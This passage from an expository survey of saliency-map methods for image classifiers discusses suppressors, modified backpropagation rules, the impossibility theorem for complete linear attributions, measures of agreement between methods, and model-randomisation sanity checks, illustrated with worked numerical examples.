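A map can also correctly show what the model uses and still mislead people about the data. This happens with suppressors, the noise-only features from the previous section. Let x₁ = s + n be a pixel with signal and noise, and let x₂ = n be the suppressor. If the signal determines the label and the noise is independent of it, the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly.

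With s = 1 and n = 10, the pixels are (11, 10) and the score is 1. The model is linear, so all four methods give (11, −10), and the suppressor accounts for 48% of the absolute attribution. The model does depend on the suppressor, since setting it to zero raises the score from 1 to 11. A removal test would confirm this dependence, and an analyst might then wrongly conclude that the pixel contains evidence for the label.

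Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this argument about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor can have a large weight in a linear model because it picks up noise that also contaminates other sensors. They therefore convert the weights into a pattern that shows how each input varies with the signal the model extracts. In the example, the conversion divides each pixel's covariance with f by the variance of f. Since f equals s, the result is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The pattern shows that only x₁ carries the signal, while the weights show that the model uses both pixels.

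An imaging model could plausibly learn something similar. If scans vary in overall brightness, a model might use a patch of empty background to correct for this when it assesses a lesion. A map that concentrates partly on that patch would look like evidence of a shortcut. Telling a suppressor from a shortcut requires checking whether the patch correlates with the labels, as well as whether the model uses it.

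### Backpropagation rules that lose track of the decision

Some methods change the backward pass to make the maps cleaner. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient goes through a ReLU only if the neuron was active on the image. Guided backpropagation keeps this condition and also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU. DeconvNet, an older method, sets negative values to zero but lets positive ones through whether or not the neuron was active.

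Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that these changes make the methods partly reconstruct the image. In the simplest case, the network's first layer has many random filters, and the map over any small patch of the image is a weighted sum of them. Guided backpropagation includes only filters that responded positively to the patch, and it gives none of them a negative weight. Each included filter therefore points partly in the direction of the patch. The filters' other components are random and cancel out in the sum, leaving a scaled copy of the patch. An ordinary gradient gives the filters both positive and negative weights, so the components along the patch cancel too and the map looks like noise.

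For DeconvNet, the sum includes filters whether or not they responded, so random filters produce noise. The image reappears if the network has max-pooling layers, because the backward pass reuses the positions where the image produced the strongest responses. In both methods each filter covers only a few pixels, which preserves local detail such as edges. The derivation assumes random filters, so it doesn't apply exactly to trained ones, but Nie and colleagues also report experiments that support it. Their result helps to explain why, in Sarpong and Commey's survey, both methods fail the test of randomising a model's weights (discussed in a later section). It also means that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet can agree on pixels along sharp edges because both reconstruct the image.

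Other rules lose information from the network's later layers, which separate one class from another. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains why. Some versions of LRP pass back only positive contributions, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives in fixed, positive proportions. After repeated mixing, the result depends little on where the relevance started.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. The rule sends 70% of A's relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, and it sends 40% of B's relevance to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts at A, the next layer receives (0.70, 0.30). If it all starts at B, the next layer receives (0.40, 0.60). After five layers, both starting points give (0.57, 0.43). If A and B stood for two classes, their maps would be practically identical.

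Sixt and colleagues tested many modified rules, including several versions of LRP and guided backpropagation, and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the parameters of later layers. Maps from the ε-rule for LRP should also depend on them in ReLU networks, because the rule equals gradient times input there and negative contributions can still cancel positive ones. A concentrated map from a positive-only rule mainly reflects what the early layers detected, which may have little to do with the class the model chose.

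### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about all methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline, which for integrated gradients is usually a single image. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution it would receive if its function were the whole model.

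The theorem concerns what such an attribution reveals about changes to feature j within a distance δ of its current value. It needs two assumptions:

1. The baseline has to include values of the feature outside that range. A black baseline satisfies this for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
2. The class of possible models has to be rich enough. For any behaviour within the range, it must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

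Now pick any two behaviours within the range, such as a score that rises with the feature and a score that falls. Someone who sees only the attributions has to decide which of the two the model has. Let the sensitivity be the probability of reporting a fall when the score falls, and the specificity the probability of not reporting one when it rises, each for the least favourable model. Whatever decision rule the person uses,

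specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than a guess.

A single pixel is enough to show how the proof works. Let its value be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.1. A complete method must assign the pixel f(1) − f(0). Between 0.9 and 1.1, one model has f(x) = x − 1 and another has f(x) = 1 − x, and straight lines connect both back to f(0) = 0. A third model is zero everywhere. All three are zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the pixel's attribution is zero in all three. Yet near x = 1, the score rises with the pixel's value in the first model, falls in the second and stays constant in the third.

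The construction can also produce a concentrated map. Let f be 9 between 0.9 and 1.1 and fall to 0 at the baseline, and include a second pixel whose value, 1, is added to the score. The map is then (9, 1), which puts 90% of the attribution on a pixel whose value can change by 10% in either direction without affecting the score.

The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. Every complete and linear method gives the same attributions on these models, so integrated gradients and SHAP agree exactly, even though their maps reveal little about the effect of nearby changes. The result also holds for groups of features, such as a cluster of highlighted pixels.

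The theorem is about what a person can infer from a map, and it applies even when methods agree. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a user can't rule out that an attribution is misleading without knowing more about the model, but not that every attribution misleads.

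Attribution methods still have many uses under the theorem. The gradient perfectly identifies sensitivity if the changes are small enough, and most attribution methods work on linear models. Comparisons with the baseline also remain valid. In the example with the map (9, 1), replacing the highlighted pixel with black lowers the score by 9.

Another option is to skip the map and query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random changes to a feature can detect a response of at least ε with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

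1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L limits how fast the score can change. With L = 1, and a 1% response to changes of up to 5%, five queries reach a sensitivity of 92% for one pixel. The cost rises exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten pixels of a watermark, and at the same rate forty pixels would need around 10¹⁶. Testing a cluster of that size requires some simplification, such as changing all its pixels together.

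Attributions might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict if brightening a pixel would raise the score, and if the model was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better.

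These experiments don't show how well a concentrated map would do on the few pixels that hold most of its attribution, because the researchers sampled ten pixels from an image for each test, and most pixels in a photograph have very little effect individually. But the results do make it hard to argue that training alone removes the problem. Using a simple model doesn't remove it either. For a family of one-variable polynomials too simple for the theorem to cover, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the models.

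*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proves that attributions to individual features can't represent even these functions, but attributions to groups of features can. Grouping suits images, where neighbouring pixels usually vary together. The paper also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair given their results on querying the model.

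### When a comparison between methods is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose a rule for comparing maps. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of the score when features are missing. Otherwise the disagreement may reflect those choices. They recommend checking in order that:

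1. both methods explain the same output, such as the same class logit, and divide the image into the same units;
2. their baselines and their treatment of missing features match;
3. the approximation error of each method is small, judged against a run with more samples or steps.

Only if all of this holds should a researcher report that the methods disagree.

The rule covers disagreement between methods. Agreement counts as further evidence only if the formulas can also produce different maps on the model in question. When two methods share every choice, a disagreement between them is meaningful, but agreement is more likely to be automatic. For example, LRP and gradient times input can pass all three checks on a ReLU network, but their agreement adds no evidence because they were bound to produce the same map.

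Occlusion and integrated gradients meet this condition on any network that isn't close to linear. If they assign similar raw values to a group of pixels, those pixels probably contribute roughly additively, and redundancy is less of a worry. The comparison has to use raw values because scaling for display would hide the tenfold difference that reveals the substitute pixel in the max(x₁, x₂) example.

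## How often methods agree, and what changes concentration

When two methods could have produced different maps but highlight the same pixels, there is a good argument that the model relies on those pixels, because methods that work differently should make different errors. If each method wrongly highlights a given irrelevant pixel 5% of the time and their errors are independent, two methods will both highlight it 0.25% of the time, and three will all highlight it about 0.01% of the time.

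Researchers who study text models use the term "evaluation by agreement" for judging measures of a word's importance by how closely they agree. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, trace this reasoning to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who expected different measures to agree closely. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, apply similar reasoning to images, arguing that heatmaps made in different ways are more credible if they highlight the same structures.

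This argument assumes that the methods' errors are independent. If half of each method's errors instead have a common cause, such as a sharp edge that both highlight, the two methods will both highlight the irrelevant pixel about 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as with independent errors. Requiring a third method with the same weakness to agree only reduces this to 2.5%.

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, found a shared error of this kind in saliency maps for a classifier of handwritten digits. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, all with a zero baseline. All three methods still showed the shape of the digit, so they agreed even after the network's learned weights were gone. The shared baseline is a plausible cause, because these methods give no attribution to pixels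 that equal it. When Shih and colleagues instead used a generated image of another digit as the baseline, the maps changed with the weights. Part of that change came from the baseline itself, because the classifier helps to generate it.

### Measuring agreement

The top-k overlap of two maps is the fraction of one map's k most important pixels that are also among the other's k most important. In an image with d pixels, two random sets of k pixels share k²/d pixels on average. For 50 pixels from a 32 × 32 image (d = 1,024), the average is 2.4. Two random sets would share ten or more pixels less than once in a thousand comparisons.

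Attribution methods don't pick pixels at random, though, so two maps can easily overlap more than chance predicts. Suppose each map's top 50 pixels consist of 30 drawn at random from the 50 sharpest edge pixels in the image and 20 drawn at random from everywhere else. On average, the maps share 30 × 30/50 = 18 edge pixels and 0.4 others, which is more than seven times the chance level, even though neither map contains any information about the model.

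A control map, such as the output of an edge filter, is therefore a fairer comparison. In this example, each map shares 30 pixels with the edge filter's output, more than it shares with the other map, so edges are enough to explain the agreement. If two methods agree on many pixels that the edge filter doesn't pick, edges can't fully explain their agreement.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels. Kendall's τ considers every possible pair of pixels:

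τ = (C − D) / number of pairs

C is the number of pairs that both maps put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

Rank correlation gives heavy weight to unimportant pixels. In a 1,024-pixel image, about 90% of all pairs consist of two pixels outside the top 50. If two maps share the same top 50 pixels but are otherwise in random order, Kendall's τ between them is only about 0.09.

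Jukić and colleagues illustrate this problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods assign most of the importance to "great", but rank the other six words in opposite orders, with values between 0.01 and 0.06. Kendall's τ is −0.43. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's r, the correlation between the values themselves, which is 0.99 in this example.

Pearson's r can overstate the agreement between concentrated maps. If two 1,024-pixel maps both have the value 100 at the same pixel and unrelated random values between 0 and 1 everywhere else, their correlation is about 0.99, even though they agree on only one pixel. Top-k overlap is easier to interpret for a claim about a few highlighted pixels, as long as the researcher also reports k and the overlap with a control map.

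### How much methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same trained models. They measured whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that the attributions differed substantially and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Krishna and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a warning against trusting a single explanation without further checks. They also caution that methods that agree closely can all be wrong, so people should justify their choice of method by evaluating it.

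Much of the other evidence comes from text models, where the features are words or parts of words. Neely and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods agreed poorly on two such models, an LSTM (which reads text word by word) and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Jukić and colleagues measured agreement on the same kinds of model, with four datasets of film reviews, film snippets and questions. The table gives the range of agreement across the datasets. Deep-SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT, and Grad-SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients. Both estimate Shapley values.

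| Pair of methods | LSTM, τ | LSTM, r | DistilBERT, τ | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16–0.28 | 0.30–0.51 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.62–0.70 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.29–0.42 | 0.54–0.71 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.15–0.43 | 0.33–0.64 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.20–0.27 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients each agree more with their own variants than with each other, as one would expect if agreement came largely from shared arithmetic. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP together provided no more evidence than either one alone.

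Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of features for a decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. I don't think this follows, because methods that measure different things can give opposite rankings and both be right, as in the investment example from the previous section.

Changing how a model is trained can also change how much the methods agree. Jukić and colleagues retrained their models with a penalty that stops the internal representations of different words from becoming too similar. For the LSTM on the question dataset, the correlation between methods rose from 0.52 to 0.98, although on one set of film reviews it fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Accuracy stayed about the same. The penalty may make the model treat words more separately, which would bring it closer to the additive models for which many formulas give the same result.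 If so, the higher agreement reflects the model's structure but doesn't confirm that each map is right.

Agreement also depends on how many features one compares. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For two methods that share o of their top k words, their measure of agreement works out as

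agreement@k = k / (2k − o)

so it is 1 when the methods pick the same words and 0.5 when they have none in common.

LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that masks words in nested groups, agreed most, especially at small k, the case closest to a few highlighted pixels. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods mask words and record how the score changes, so they may share errors from that procedure. Kamp and colleagues also note a different result from Krishna and colleagues, who had found higher agreement among gradient-based methods.

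Kamp and colleagues then let k vary, counting a word only if its attribution was above the sentence's average and higher than both neighbours'. This selected 4.5 words on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Compared with a fixed k of 4, agreement improved for integrated gradients and gradient times input, so part of the earlier disagreement came from the cut-off. These figures don't transfer directly to images. The sentence pairs average 21 tokens (words or parts of words), so two random sets of four tokens would overlap by 19% on average, compared with 5% for two random sets of 50 pixels out of 1,024.

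Schlegel and Hänsch trained a network to detect floodwater in satellite radar images, then replaced one region at a time and recorded how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere. Even with this one kind of method, varying the size and shape of the regions, and what replaced them, produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps. A common replacement is the lowest value in the image channel, but water also appears dark on radar, so filling a region this way can add evidence of water.

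Two methods that used this fill would share the error. Repeating one method with several fills may therefore provide more independent evidence than running several methods with the same fill.

### Different models with the same prediction

Thackshanaramana studied a different kind of disagreement, using tables of data such as medical and financial records. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and selected the cases where all five models predicted the same class. It then compared the models' SHAP attributions two at a time, which gave 93,510 comparisons. In 76.8% of them, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had no top-three feature in common. (The paper ties these percentages to 20 datasets in one place, but its total covers 24.)

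The explanation method was SHAP throughout, so this disagreement is between models. Two models can reach the same prediction from different features, and accurate maps of them should then differ. On an income dataset, for example, according to SHAP, one tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Both explanations could be correct. The 76.8% figure is therefore not evidence that SHAP is unreliable or that it would disagree with another method on either model.

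The study computed SHAP values with an exact algorithm for the trees and a sampling algorithm for logistic regression, but repeated runs of the sampling algorithm varied far less than the attributions did between models. A bigger caveat is that the gap between model types shrank when Thackshanaramana used LIME. Under SHAP, Spearman's ρ was 0.261 higher between two tree-based models than between a tree-based and a linear model, but under LIME it was only 0.078 higher.

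The headline percentage also makes the disagreement sound worse than it is. With 20 features, two random sets of three would differ on at least one feature 99.9% of the time and share none 60% of the time. The models agreed much more than random sets would.

For image classifiers, the most relevant result may be the one for neural networks. Even when two neural networks had the same architecture, their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.55. A concentrated map therefore describes one trained network, and a retrained copy with the same predictions may rely on something else. (The section on minimal sufficient sets covers such differences in images.)

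### What makes maps more concentrated

Researchers have found several ways to make maps more concentrated, but a higher Gini index doesn't show that a model has come to rely on fewer pixels. The index doesn't depend on where the important pixels are, so a map that highlights the wrong pixels can score as high as one that highlights the right ones. If a model depends equally on every pixel, a faithful map has a Gini index near zero, and a highly concentrated map is misleading.

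Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, measured concentration and faithfulness separately. They pruned an image classifier by deleting its smallest weights, resetting the others to their initial values and retraining. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original even after removing 70% of the weights. At every level of pruning, integrated gradients gave more concentrated maps than the plain gradient. Both methods were applied to the same network, so the gap in concentration can't reflect a difference in what the network relied on.

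Suwal and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with neutral values, such as the average of their neighbours, and recording how fast accuracy fell. With integrated gradients, concentration peaked when they had pruned about 20% of the weights, but faithfulness had barely changed. Faithfulness was highest at 50–70% pruning, where the maps looked noisier. The most concentrated maps were therefore not the most faithful, though pruning also altered the network and may well have altered what it relied on.

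Adversarial training is another way to increase concentration. It replaces each training image with an altered copy, in which every pixel may change by up to ε in whatever direction most increases the model's error. Chalasani and colleagues analysed the effect on one-layer networks. For a group of features that is independent of the others given the label, they prove that the average weight update satisfies

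Δ ≤ g · (a − ε)

where g is never negative, a is the group's average directed strength (counted as negative if the weights point the wrong way), and a positive Δ means that the weights grow. If ε is 0.1, a group with a strength of 0.05 has an upper limit of −0.05g, so its weights shrink on average. For a group with a strength of 0.3, the limit is +0.2g, which leaves room for growth. In a one-layer network, a feature with zero weight has no effect on the output and receives no attribution from integrated gradients. Here, then, a more concentrated map does reflect a change in reliance.

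The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues ran experiments on them. They compared adversarial training to training with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients maps compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Type of model | Adversarial training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
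| MNIST (digits) | Deep network | +0.06 | +0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | +0.06 | +0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Deep network | +0.081 | +0.022 |
| Mushroom (table) | Logistic regression | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Spambase (table) | Logistic regression | +0.17 | +0.15 |

The L1 penalty worked about as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, where each weight belongs to one feature. It had much less effect on the deep networks, probably because a pixel can influence the output through many weights.

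Adversarial training teaches a deep network to withstand small changes to its input, so it alters reliance in the sense of sensitivity. The Gini figures don't show whether fewer pixels became sufficient or necessary for the decision. DeepSHAP maps also became more concentrated, but DeepSHAP and integrated gradients give nearly the same results on simple models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent method would be.

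A more direct approach is to reward concentration during training. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, minimise

prediction error − 2λG

where G is the Gini index of each feature's average absolute attribution across the dataset, and λ sets the strength of the reward. They calculate the attributions with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines from the training data.

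Rewarding a network for concentrated attributions during training could in principle change the attributions without changing how the model responds near a given input, because the impossibility theorem covers expected gradients. Erion and colleagues tested such a reward by training networks to predict ten-year survival from the medical data of only 100 patients, repeating this 200 times with different samples. The reward produced more concentrated attributions and better predictions for new patients than several standard penalties did. Changing only the attributions could not have improved the predictions, so the models themselves must have changed. The better predictions don't prove that the models used fewer features, although that would be a natural explanation with so little data.

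This reward wouldn't suit most image classifiers, because it favours the same few features across the whole dataset, and an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. For images, Erion and colleagues instead penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which makes maps smoother but not necessarily more concentrated. With a strong penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 85%, but on very noisy images it was more than double the ordinary model's. The penalty therefore changed the model as well as its maps, whereas SmoothGrad changes only the maps.

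## Randomising the model: does the map depend on what was learned?

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If its saliency map for a photograph of a bicycle highlights the same forty pixels as a trained network's map, those pixels would have stood out without any training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers have argued about how to interpret the results ever since.

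### The two tests

The first test destroys the model's weights, starting at the output:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, recompute the map, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

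In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gives the same map for both networks, it can't be explaining anything about how images relate to their labels, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis.

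They ran the first test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. To compare maps, they used Spearman's ρ with and without the signs of the attributions. On the photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges. Comparing real maps with random noise gave values close to zero on all four measures.

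| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed | Signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change | Changed, but most of the digit still had positive importance |

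Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same when the weights were randomised. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and for one with completely random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no model or training data. For some methods the two looked strikingly similar, and the maps closest to the edge detector's output came from the methods that barely responded to randomisation. A tiny network with one random 3 × 3 filter helps to explain this. Its gradient at each pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, but at an edge the pattern changes and the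 edge shows up on the map.

Edges often coincide with the object a classifier names, so an edge map can look like a good explanation to someone who already knows the answer.

### Signs, absolute values and multiplying by the input

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depend on the measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco (a small bird), the bird was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks had been randomised. The maps also remained similar to the originals when measured by SSIM, HOG similarity and Spearman's ρ on absolute values. But Spearman's ρ on signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

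A made-up digit shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of its pixels are black (value 0) and 20% are white (value 1), and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients between −1 and 1. In both maps, all the importance falls on the white pixels. Spearman's ρ between the maps is about 0.98 with absolute values and 0 with signs. Both maps also have a Gini index of about 0.87, so multiplying by the image is enough to produce two maps concentrated on the same pixels.

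*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly replied to the original tests that integrated gradients passes if the attributions keep their signs. That is a fair defence of the method, because the sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. But it doesn't help much with a concentrated map, because the claim there is usually about which pixels matter. In the example above, the location of those pixels comes entirely from the image.

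Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by randomising an Inception network and computing integrated gradients maps with and without the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ (image minus baseline). They used ten sets of random weights at each step. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half what it was with the multiplier. Spearman's ρ was close to zero in both cases, so it did not show this difference.

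They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the multiplier, and the median cosine similarity was near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and adding up the attributions over the list cancels much of what the multiplier contributes. The persistence that Adebayo and colleagues found is therefore partly a property of images, and conclusions from image models don't transfer directly to text.

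Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, an easy check for any concentrated map. If the bright pixels disappear without it, they may come more from the image than from the gradients. They also found that random weights make the network's output less smooth, so the usual approximation of the integral becomes less accurate. Some of the change in a map after randomisation could therefore be numerical error.

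### When a correct map should stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tests used images where a correct map might not change when the model is randomised. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may respond mainly to it too. The two networks' maps could then be similar because both are correct.

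In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the model learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

Here E(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map of image x for a model trained on task t, E(x; M′) is the map for a random model, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only the image's natural task.

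They then designed tasks where a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one, and compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that it had to name.
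- They joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. A network that they had fine-tuned to 77% accuracy produced maps that highlighted only the espresso. A random network, and the same network before fine-tuning, produced maps that highlighted both halves.

Both methods passed all of these tests, so guided backpropagation can respond to training, at least when training changes which object matters. The researchers only judged example maps by eye, without similarity scores. The test results are also consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation depends little on the later layers, because training on these tasks probably changed the early layers as well.

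But the objection doesn't make guided backpropagation any more useful for an ordinary photograph with one central object. If the trained and random networks give the same map there, someone who sees only the map can't tell which network produced it. Yona and Greenfeld showed that the method is sometimes sensitive to randomisation, but this doesn't show that a particular map reflects learning.

The same objection applies to shuffled labels, which they didn't test. A network that has memorised wrong labels for handwritten digits still has to recognise each image by its strokes, since the background is blank. Even a perfect saliency method should therefore highlight the strokes.

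### Why noisy maps do well and stable maps may be right

Binder and colleagues noticed that the randomisation test and tests that alter the image give opposite rankings. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies. The networks' probabilities fell faster with the rankings from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with those from gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet the gradient methods did better when the researchers randomised the weights. (The next section but one covers the problems with tests that remove pixels.)

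Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For matching windows A and B of two maps, it is

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where the μ are the average values in each window, the σ² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so the second fraction is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returns random noise gets a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

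The other part concerns the network itself, whose lower layers still contain everything they learned when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a correct map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and found that LRP maps kept much of their structure. The maps still marked lakes and grass as unimportant and still showed the outline of a fish or a golf ball.

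Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has random weights from a normal distribution around zero, and its inputs fall into two groups of equal number, with every input in the strong group at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. If the weak group has ten times as many inputs as the strong group, the limit rises to about 10%. A region that strongly activates the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output, whatever the random weights are.

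Randomising a layer changes some networks even less. ResNets have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. After one late layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the LRP maps barely changed. The logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

These arguments are convincing for partial randomisation but weaker for complete randomisation, which leaves no learned features in the lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even then. For a concentrated map, comparison with a completely random network is therefore more informative than comparison with a partly random one. If the bright pixels remain only while the lower layers are intact, they could still mark something the network learned to detect.

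Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests and later practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain beneath random ones. Under this test, the SSIM scores of gradient methods rose sharply, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only a little, from about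 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into bins and calculates their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The idea is that a random network's map should contain less information and more disorder. With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best on every dataset. A control that assigned random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but still ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings.

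Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Efficient MPRT scored higher than the original test in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, and no test scored above 0.74. They report that every attribution method changed to some degree after randomisation and so passes a yes-or-no test. This seems to conflict with the original verdict that guided backpropagation failed, and suggests that a yes-or-no test needs a stated threshold.

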